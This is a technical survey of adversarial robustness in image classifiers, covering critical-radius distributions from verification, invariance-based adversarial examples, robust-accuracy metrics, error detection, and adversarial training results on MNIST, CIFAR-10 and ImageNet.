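Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured critical radii for 12 MNIST networks. All were fully connected ReLU networks with conventional training. For each network they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped the ones it misclassified, which left 2,301 pairs of network and image. (Misclassified images have critical radii too, which the next section discusses.)

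A complete verifier only determines whether the class can change within a given perturbation size. But an image that is stable at one size is also stable at all smaller sizes, and a counterexample found at one size is also valid at all larger ones. Repeating the verification at well-chosen sizes therefore narrows the range that contains the critical radius. Bosman and colleagues used 200 ℓ∞ sizes, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If an image was stable at 0.003 and the verifier found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003, so the recorded radii are slightly too low. On training images, each radius took about 12 verifier runs on average, with a limit of one hour per run. In 61 of the 2,301 cases, time-outs or other failures left a wider gap between the largest size proven stable and the smallest size with a counterexample.

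These are the results for six of the networks on test images:

| Network | Test accuracy | Smallest radius | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| net_256x2 | 99.5% | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8% | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.027 |

The mean radii are equivalent to 7 to 17 grey levels out of 255. Accuracy predicts them poorly. The network with 99.6% accuracy has a mean radius of 0.038, while a network with more than fourteen times as many errors has a larger mean radius of 0.068.

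Which of these two networks is more robust also depends on the perturbation size. Among the training images that each classified correctly, the more accurate network was stable on 100% at a size of 0.012 and the less accurate one on 93%. At a size of 0.04, the more accurate network was stable on only 49% and the less accurate one on 66%. Reporting robust accuracy at a single size would have hidden this reversal. This is Bosman and colleagues' main argument for reporting the whole distribution of radii.

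For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test on at most 100 images did not reject a log-normal distribution of the radii, in which the logarithm of the radius follows the normal bell curve. Under this distribution, most images have fairly small radii and a few have much larger ones. Other similar distributions might also have passed the test. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images for some of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values on a grid. The log-normal distribution is probably best treated as a convenient approximation.

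### How fast failures build up

An invented example shows what such a distribution implies for robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a test accuracy of 99%, and the critical radii of its correctly classified images are log-normal with a median of 0.02 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of these images with a radius below $\varepsilon$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\varepsilon / 0.02)}{0.5}\right),$$

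where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Perturbation size ε | Share that fails | Robust accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.3% | 98.7% | 0.3 points |
| 0.01 | 8% | 90.8% | 8.2 points |
| 0.02 | 50% | 49.5% | 49.5 points |
| 0.03 | 79% | 20.7% | 78.3 points |
| 0.04 | 92% | 8.2% | 90.8 points |

For perturbations of size 0.005, this classifier's robust accuracy is almost equal to its test accuracy. At 0.03, six times as large, a perturbation can make the classifier mislabel about four in five of the images it originally classified correctly. Neither result can be inferred from the other without knowing how the radii are distributed.

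The spread in this example is realistic. For one of the 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues report a mean radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on training images, and a log-normal distribution with these values has a log standard deviation of about 0.5. The median of 0.02 is somewhat pessimistic, since the same calculation gives a median of about 0.024 for nn, the network with the smallest mean radius.

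### Whether the same images are borderline for every network

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images for any of the 12 networks. They conclude that measuring the training images is enough to describe a network's robustness. However, the mean radius is between 3% and 11% lower on test images for ten of the networks, and the same for the other two. Because every network was measured on the same 100 test images, the lower means may only reflect that those images are slightly harder than the training images.

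Which test digits are borderline, with the smallest radii, depends mostly on the network. Bosman and colleagues compared how networks rank the same images by radius, using rank correlations, which are 1 if two networks put the images in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images but only 0.39 on test images, where individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. At a correlation of 0.39, one network's ranking accounts for about 15% of the variation in another's. This is further evidence against ambiguity as the main cause, since an ambiguous digit should be difficult for every network.

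Bosman and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it. They retrained two of the network designs with ℓ∞ perturbation sizes of 0.2 and 0.3. The mean radius on test images rose from about 0.03 to 0.17 and 0.27 for nn, and from about 0.07 to 0.22 and 0.29 for relu_4_1024. No single shape seems to describe the radii of all networks. The log-normal shape no longer fitted the test radii of any of these four retrained networks. On traffic signs, however, the statistical test rejected that shape for both conventionally trained fully connected networks, but not for some of the retrained ones.

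These results are also less reliable for networks that are harder to verify. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier produced no result at all for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network. Bosman and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusions about critical radii for CIFAR-10.

### When the true label changes too

A radius of 0.29 allows every pixel to change by up to 74 of 255 grey levels, which can be enough to turn one digit into another. Robust accuracy assumes that the original label remains correct for every allowed perturbation. If a perturbation changes the correct label, a classifier that keeps its original prediction is wrong even though its output is stable.

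*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the image changes enough that people see something different but the classifier's prediction stays the same. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the prediction without changing what people see.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images near MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used that image to guide its changes to the digit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the size limit. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result chose the same new digit.

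| ℓ∞ size | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These results limit the robust accuracy of even a perfect classifier. At a perturbation size of 0.4, a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its prediction for 88% of the digits altered by hand, so its robust accuracy on those digits could be at most 12%.

Yet Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% for perturbations of this size. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on the 100 digits that their program had altered. It gave the original label for 96% of them, but its labels matched people's for only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's for 12%. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, which is often a mistake for perturbations of this size.

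Test accuracy doesn't reveal this failure either, because the MNIST test digits are centred and upright and probably include few like the altered ones. Networks can therefore rely on patterns that are very stable but have little to do with the shape of a digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but would be a poor way to recognise an 8 in general.

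Training for stability can make the problem worse. Among the digits that people relabelled after a change of size 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that size gave it for none. The sample is small because the program changed the label of only 21 digits. Networks agreed with people more often when the training images were also shifted and rotated, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

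Finding a perfect measure of distance to solve this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, every image of a 3 would be closer to any other 3 than to an image of any other digit. One labelled example of each digit would then be enough to classify every image by its nearest example.

This objection is convincing for large perturbations but explains little about failures under small ones. Even when altering the digits by hand, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label of only about a quarter of them with perturbations of size 0.3, more than four times the mean critical radius of any of the 12 conventionally trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, and work by Tsipras and colleagues in which changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The customary size of 8/255 is less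 than a third of either.

Their ImageNet examples include an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain; the customary size is 4/255. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an ℓ2 length of 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird recognisable. A classifier required to keep its output the same under any change up to that length would therefore have to ignore the pineapple.

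### Excusing changes of class near the boundary

Since a classifier must have a decision boundary somewhere, some researchers propose not counting every change of class as an error. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, draw an ℓ2 ball of the same radius around each of many labelled images. They treat the correct label as uncertain wherever the balls of two images with different labels overlap, and ignore any change of class there.

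They tested this on 1,000 correctly classified images per network, using random changes and radii large enough to produce many overlaps. Few of the errors turned out to be excusable:

| Network | Errors found | In an overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 15,573 | 279 | 1.8% |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 12,098 | 342 | 2.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 5,158 | 184 | 3.6% |

This suggests that expected boundaries account for few of the errors that random changes cause. A gradient search might give different shares because it is designed to move towards the boundary.

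The rule can also leave real errors uncounted. Suppose the balls have radius 1 and an image of a 3 is 1.5 away from an image of a 5. An altered copy at a distance of 0.6 from the 3 and 0.9 from the 5 lies in both balls, so labelling it "5" doesn't count as an error, even though it is closer to the 3 and may look like a 3. At small radii the rule makes almost no difference, because images with different labels are usually too far apart for their balls to overlap.

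Another proposal requires stability only when the classifier is confident, meaning its softmax probability for the predicted class is above a threshold. At the boundary, the two highest-scoring classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 50%. A classifier can therefore meet this requirement at every input, despite the argument that a boundary must exist.

The requirement comes in two versions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires that a confident prediction not change to any other class within the perturbation set. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* calls this version asymmetric and finds that it can fail even for networks that seem secure. The paper proposes a symmetric version, which forbids a change only if both predictions are confident. The symmetric version is reasonable if a person checks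 the uncertain cases.

For example, with two classes and a threshold of 90%, a confident prediction has a margin above $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the difference between the two scores changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, a confidently classified image is at least 0.22 from the boundary, so the asymmetric version holds for perturbations up to that size. An image must move at least 0.44 to go from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other, so the symmetric version holds for perturbations twice as large.

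Under either version, confidence cannot replace measuring the critical radius. The ResNet-56 classified the CIFAR-10 photograph with at least 99.96% confidence, but its prediction could change within a distance of about 0.07. The network therefore fails the asymmetric version at that distance for any threshold below 99.96%.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes upper and lower bounds on the lowest confidence threshold that guarantees robustness to a given kind of change, rather than fixing a threshold in advance. In one experiment, this threshold is the confidence above which covering part of an image can never turn a predicted 2 into a 3.

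Proving such properties is much harder than certifying a single image, because the proof has to cover every pair of nearby inputs. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, earlier verification of the asymmetric version handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The paper's method handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, which is fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

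## Images the classifier already gets wrong

Bosman and colleagues measured critical radii only for correctly classified images, but wrong predictions can also be stable or unstable. Stability depends only on whether the prediction stays the same under small perturbations, not on whether it matches the true label. Every image therefore belongs to one of four groups: correct and stable, correct and unstable, wrong and stable, or wrong and unstable.

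Suppose a developer runs a complete verifier on a classifier's predictions for 10,000 test images, with these invented results:

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,000 | 2,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 7,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |

These counts give four different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 9,500 / 10,000 | 95% |
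| Robust accuracy | 7,000 / 10,000 | 70% |
| Share of stable predictions | 7,200 / 10,000 | 72% |
| Failure rate among initially correct images | 2,500 / 9,500 | 26.3% |

The accuracy gap is 25 percentage points. The share of stable predictions is two points higher than robust accuracy because it includes the 200 stable errors. With ten equally common classes, the difference between the two is 90 points for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

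Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, prove two formulas that connect these rates. The share of images that are wrong already or become wrong under some perturbation is

$$5\% + 95\% \times 26.3\% = 30\%,$$

which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The share of unstable predictions is

$$95\% \times 26.3\% + 5\% \times 60\% = 28\%,$$

where 60% is the share of wrong predictions that are unstable. Only the second formula depends on that share, so a developer can raise robust accuracy without affecting the stability of the errors.

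When a small perturbation changes the classifier's output for an image it already gets wrong, the new output can be the correct class or a different wrong one. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) therefore sorts training images into five groups instead of four. Three of the groups are for misclassified images, which it sorts by whether an attack succeeds and which class the classifier assigns to the altered copy.

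### Leaving out the initial errors

Bosman and colleagues note that some papers calculate robust accuracy only over the images that the classifier gets right before perturbation. In the example, this gives 7,000 / 9,500 = 73.7% instead of 70%. Multiplying 73.7% by the test accuracy of 95% converts it back to 70%. The difference is small for an accurate classifier, but if test accuracy were 60%, a reported 73.7% would mean a robust accuracy of only 44% over all test images.

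The choice can also reverse a ranking. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, give results for UAT++ and RST, two robust training methods that add 100,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The last column assumes that the attack never corrects an error:

| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of initially correct images that stay correct |
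|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% | 69.0% |
| RST | 88.24% | 59.60% | 67.5% |

RST has slightly higher accuracy under attack than UAT++, but UAT++ does better if we exclude the images each classifier already gets wrong before the attack. The same reversal occurs with 500,000 unlabelled images.

Robust accuracy is a better basis for choosing a classifier than the share of initially correct images that stay correct, because that share rises when a classifier gets fragile images wrong from the start. Suppose the classifier in the invented example misclassified 1,000 of its 2,500 correct but unstable images before any perturbation. Its test accuracy would fall to 85% and its robust accuracy would stay at 70%, but that share would rise from 73.7% to 82.4%.

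### Stable errors

The verifier in the example proves that 7,200 predictions are stable, and 200 of those are wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a wrong prediction guarantees only that the classifier makes the same mistake throughout the certified radius. Certifying correctness would require the true label while the classifier is in use, and no current method comes close to providing that. This is why certified robust accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

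A user who has a certificate but no label may want to know whether certified predictions are right more often. That depends on how many of the errors are stable. With the example's invented counts, 2.8% of the stable predictions are wrong, compared with 10.7% of the unstable ones. If 400 of the 500 errors were stable, 5.4% of the stable predictions would be wrong, compared with 3.8% of the unstable ones.

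Some real classifiers make many errors that are stable under small changes to the image. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. They scored each prediction by how often its label stayed the same and how little its probability changed. On OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, the average score was far above the classifiers' accuracy, so many wrong predictions were stable under these changes. Training the whole network on the retinal scans did not remove this gap. Part of the gap arose because the classes occur in different proportions in the training and test images, which biases a classifier towards the classes that were common in training. Correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap.

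When an error is unstable, the output range may include the right answer, but someone who doesn't know the label can't tell from the range which answer is right. Suppose the sign of a single output determines the class, and an image labelled +1 gets an output of −0.2 with a range of [−1.2, 0.8]. The classifier returns the wrong class, even though part of the range is above zero. An image labelled −1 could have the same output and range, and then the prediction would be correct. The range only shows that the prediction is easy to change, which may be a reason to have a person check it.

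### Whether a small radius is a sign of error

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested whether the distance to the decision boundary can help to detect errors. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Exact critical radii take too long to compute for networks of this size, so they estimated them in two ways:

- RR-BS computes the gradient once to find a direction that makes the predicted class less likely. It moves every pixel value by the same amount in that direction and doubles the amount until the prediction changes. It then narrows down the point of change by repeated halving, with at most 25 runs of the network.
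- RR-Fast measures how quickly the predicted class's lead over each rival shrinks in that direction, then assumes that it keeps shrinking at the same rate. For example, a lead of 4 that shrinks by 200 per unit of distance is gone at 0.02, and a lead of 3 that shrinks by 100 is gone at 0.03. The estimate is the smaller distance, 0.02.

Neither estimate is a certificate. RR-BS searches in only one direction, so the true boundary may be closer. RR-Fast can also be wrong because the rates change along the way.

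Misclassified images tended to be closer to the decision boundary. For a conventionally trained ResNet18, the median estimated radius was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. But the two groups overlap, so any threshold on the radius misses some errors and rejects some correct predictions.

The usual way to detect errors is to reject predictions with a low softmax probability. To compare this with the radius, Yan and Weng report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also report how many correct predictions a user would have to reject in order to catch 95% of the errors. These are the results for networks trained with their own method, with the radius estimated by RR-BS:

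| Data and network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, radius | Correct predictions rejected, softmax | Correct predictions rejected, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.937 | 0.959 | 33.8% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.894 | 0.893 | 36.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 47.4% | 53.1% |

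The radius detects errors better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet. The largest advantage in the table is uncertain, because the 33.8% figure has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points over three runs. On ImageNet, the softmax probability of a conventionally trained network also detected errors better than the radius, with an AUROC of 0.864.

Radius Aware Training (RAT) is meant to separate the two groups further. When the network classifies a training image correctly, RAT trains it on a copy altered to be harder to classify, as adversarial training does. When the network gets an image wrong, RAT uses a copy altered to be easier to classify, so the network can leave the original misclassified if a small change to the image would give the right answer. On CIFAR-10, RAT raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.926 to 0.959, but ordinary adversarial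 training with the same small perturbations reached 0.955, and the difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs.

Even the best result in the table would give a user many false alarms. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet is 97.6% accurate, so it makes about 240 errors in 10,000 images. A threshold that catches 228 of them also rejects about 1,335 correct predictions, so only about one in seven rejected predictions is wrong. The 12 errors it misses are those with the largest estimated radii. When Yan and Weng considered only predictions above a minimum softmax probability, raising that minimum made every score they tested worse at detecting errors, though the radius worsened least.

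Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, tried the same idea five years earlier, using a verifier instead of attacks. They computed lower limits on the critical radius for 34 small networks, 31 trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. In every network, the average limit was higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, although each average covers only ten images. For an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, they rejected every image whose limit was below 0.01. This rejected 75 of 100 misclassified images and 3 of 100 correctly classified ones.

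Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 randomly chosen images of each kind and caught 80 errors. This is weak confirmation, because the network makes only 138 errors on the whole test set, so the two groups of errors must share at least 62 images. They also did not compare the radius with softmax probability, so their results do not show that the verifier was worth running.

Kalita and Singh compared stability under their six mild changes with softmax probability as ways to detect errors on clean images. Across 201 evaluations, stability did worse in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

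Their explanation starts from what a change of class requires. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the scores. For the class to change, the predicted class's score must fall and a rival's score must rise by at least $\gamma$ in total. Two changes with a given combined Euclidean length have the largest sum when they are equal, so the class can change only if

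$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The lead $\gamma$ is already known from the unaltered image, so stability can add information only if scores move more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead. In the experiments, they barely did. At a fixed lead, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

Stability was more useful when the softmax probability was misleading. It beat the lead on images with added noise, but not on images changed in other ways. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, stability separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax probability. An attacker who knows about the check can avoid it, but then succeeds much less often.

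Testing six fixed changes is cruder than searching for the boundary, which may explain why Yan and Weng got better results on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet result, however, agrees with Kalita and Singh's finding. A small radius is a sign of error, but on clean images it often adds little information beyond the softmax probability.

### Misclassified images in robust training

At least one training method treated misclassified images separately before RAT did. Wang and colleagues started with a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87% of its training images correctly. They selected the 13% it got wrong and another 13% it got right, then retrained the network. Robust accuracy fell sharply when they left the misclassified group unperturbed during training, but hardly changed when they did the same with the correctly classified group.

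This does not prove that misclassification makes an image important. Misclassified images are probably closer to the decision boundary than most correctly classified ones, so a fairer comparison would use correctly classified images that are equally close.

MART, a training method based on this result, trains on attacked images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's class probabilities. The penalty has a weight of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the true class for the unaltered image. An image with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.1, and an image with $p = 0.2$ gets 0.8, so the penalty acts mainly on images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong.

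For a large network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, the best results during training were:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under a second attack, CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |

TRADES also penalises changes in the probabilities, but gives every image the same weight. MART outperforms it by two to three points under these attacks. All the figures are upper limits, and Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

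According to *A3T* (2022), an image is misclassified because training images of another class lie close to it, and MART fills the space around it with more samples of both classes. A3T takes the opposite approach and alters misclassified images to make them easier to classify, which reduces their influence on the decision boundary. RAT later also altered them to be easier to classify, but with the aim of making errors easier to detect.

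### Small changes that conceal errors

The same kind of alteration can make a poor classifier look good in a test. Tao and colleagues call an altered image a "hypocritical example" if the classifier gets the original wrong and the altered copy right. They find such copies with projected gradient descent, lowering the loss for the true class instead of raising it.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, about 90% of which were wrong. Its accuracy was 9.8% on unaltered test images and 100% on test images altered by at most 8/255 per pixel value. Other classifiers behaved similarly:

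| CIFAR-10 classifier | Unaltered images | Altered to mislead | Altered to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network before any training | 8.56% | 0.00% | 99.56% |
| WideResNet, random labels | 10.21% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet, correct labels | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.05% | 53.32% | 95.17% |

The first two classifiers have learned nothing useful, yet nearly every image has an altered copy that they label correctly. Their wide range of outputs includes the right answer but doesn't make them usable, because someone has to know the right answer to find that copy. In use, the images are unaltered and accuracy is about 10%.

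Tao and colleagues describe how this could deceive a buyer. Many developers collect test images from the internet and label them by hand, and checking the labels would not reveal a change of 8/255 in the pixels. If the buyer requires 99.9% accuracy, a classifier could pass on the altered images and then fail on ordinary ones. In the experiments, the attacker could use the classifier's own gradients. They leave open whether images altered for one poor classifier would also help another.

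Robust training makes it harder, but not impossible, to conceal errors. The alterations corrected 81% of the errors of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 75% of those of the TRADES network. The two formulas for the invented example show why TRADES could have an advantage. It penalises instability for every image, while adversarial training targets robust accuracy, which does not depend on whether errors are stable. On TinyImageNet, however, the alterations corrected more of the errors after TRADES (52%) than after adversarial training (47%), which Tao and colleagues attribute to a penalty that was too weak for this data.

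They also tested an ℓ∞-dist net, a type of network with built-in limits on its sensitivity. For nearly half of its errors, they could prove that no alteration within the allowed size would produce the right answer. With such a proof, a tester can be sure that tampering of that size cannot hide the error, though the proof doesn't help someone who relies on the prediction.

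## How large the gap is in current classifiers, and what narrowing it costs

The conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network in the first section had a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, gives the same figure for a conventionally trained network and also reports 0% at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. An entry from October 2020 has almost the same test accuracy but a very different robust accuracy:

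| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 size 0.5 | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.8 points |
| Adversarial training, extra data | 94.74% | 80.53% | 14.2 points |

On 10,000 test images, one of the two networks classifies four more correctly than the other. The two networks are a real counterpart to the classifiers with slopes of 1 and 20, although the second network is also larger.

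Conventionally trained ImageNet networks are similarly fragile. The results of Sutton and colleagues imply that their ResNet50 has a robust accuracy of at most 4.1% for changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 5. ImageNet robustness is usually measured on a different set of changes, those with an ℓ∞ size of up to 4/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1 in a 224 × 224 image.

### Training against the worst perturbation

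Conventional training adjusts a network's constants to lower its average loss, a number that rises as the probability of the true class falls. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input near each training image instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal for CIFAR-10 as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

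where $\theta$ stands for the network's constants, $L$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. Each training step works like this:

1. The program adds a small random change to every image in a batch.
2. It runs ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 2/255, to raise the loss.
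3. It adjusts the network's constants to lower the loss on the altered copies.

With the ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as a conventional one. Bartoldson and colleagues also used the TRADES loss.

The invented data set with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows why adversarial training can lower test accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the worst-case perturbation lowers the mean margin of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, but the strong feature's usual margin only from 1 to 0.94. Adversarial training at this $\varepsilon$ would therefore favour the strong feature, although it is less accurate on unaltered images than the weak features combined.

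In a deep network, the attack used in adversarial training may miss the worst input. Brau and colleagues point out that the training then minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it guarantees nothing about the finished network. Other defences have lost all or nearly all of their accuracy under stronger attacks. In 2020, RobustBench listed one defended CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%, and another with 91.03% and 0%.

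### Results for 186 robust classifiers

*VanillaBench* covers 186 robust models from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. "Best" in the table means the highest robust accuracy:

| Data and perturbation size | Models | Mean test accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best model, test | Best model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
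| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy gap of 18.3 points, and the best ImageNet model has a gap of 16.7 points. The ImageNet perturbations are only half as large, so the smaller gap doesn't show that large photographs are easier to protect. All these gaps are lower bounds, because AutoAttack can miss failures.

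Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The best-known early adversarially trained network, from 2018, reached 44.04%. The top model on the leaderboard reached 65.87% in October 2020 and 75.28% in 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer models. Better ones may exist elsewhere, but in 2026 Brau and colleagues still gave a 2024 result of 74% as the best for CIFAR-10.

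On ImageNet, larger robust networks tend to be both more accurate and more stable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four networks on the same 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
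| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The gap under AutoAttack is 28.8 points for ResNet-101 and 17.4 for Swin-L. Model size explains only part of the difference, because ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation. ResNet-101 would look 4.3 points more robust under 100 steps of projected gradient descent than under AutoAttack.

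### The cost in test accuracy

To estimate what robust training costs, *VanillaBench* compares each robust model with a conventionally trained network of the same architecture. Where no published accuracy exists for that architecture, it uses a related one as a proxy. These are the average losses in test accuracy, with the number of models in brackets:

| Data and perturbation size | All matches | Exact matches only |
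|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 points (96) | 7.92 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 points (20) | 4.04 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 points (38) | 13.96 points (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 points (30) | 8.52 points (30) |

A loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 means that the network misclassifies about one unaltered image in eight instead of one in twenty.

The matching is rough, because 94 of the 184 matches use a proxy. The proxy for the WideResNet-70-16 is a much smaller WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy. The best ℓ2 model beats this proxy by 0.17 points, but a conventionally trained WideResNet-70-16 might have beaten both, so the comparison doesn't show that the model became robust without losing accuracy.

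Even the exactly matched models differ in more than their training objective. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models meant to resist ℓ∞ perturbations used extra data, and most of the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe although an improved one exists. Both differences probably make the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images look smaller than it is.

The averages also include many early models and may overstate how much accuracy the best recent ones lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ changes have a mean test accuracy of 93.65%, about two points below the median baseline of 96%. But a developer who doesn't need robustness could choose a different architecture, and the most accurate conventional models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best conventional one.

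### How far more computing power can narrow the gap

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether larger networks and more data could close the gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images from image generators. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfectly realistic generated images, one of these is

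$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data set grow, but $E$ remains. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas were useful for planning. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. A larger run, which used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% test accuracy.

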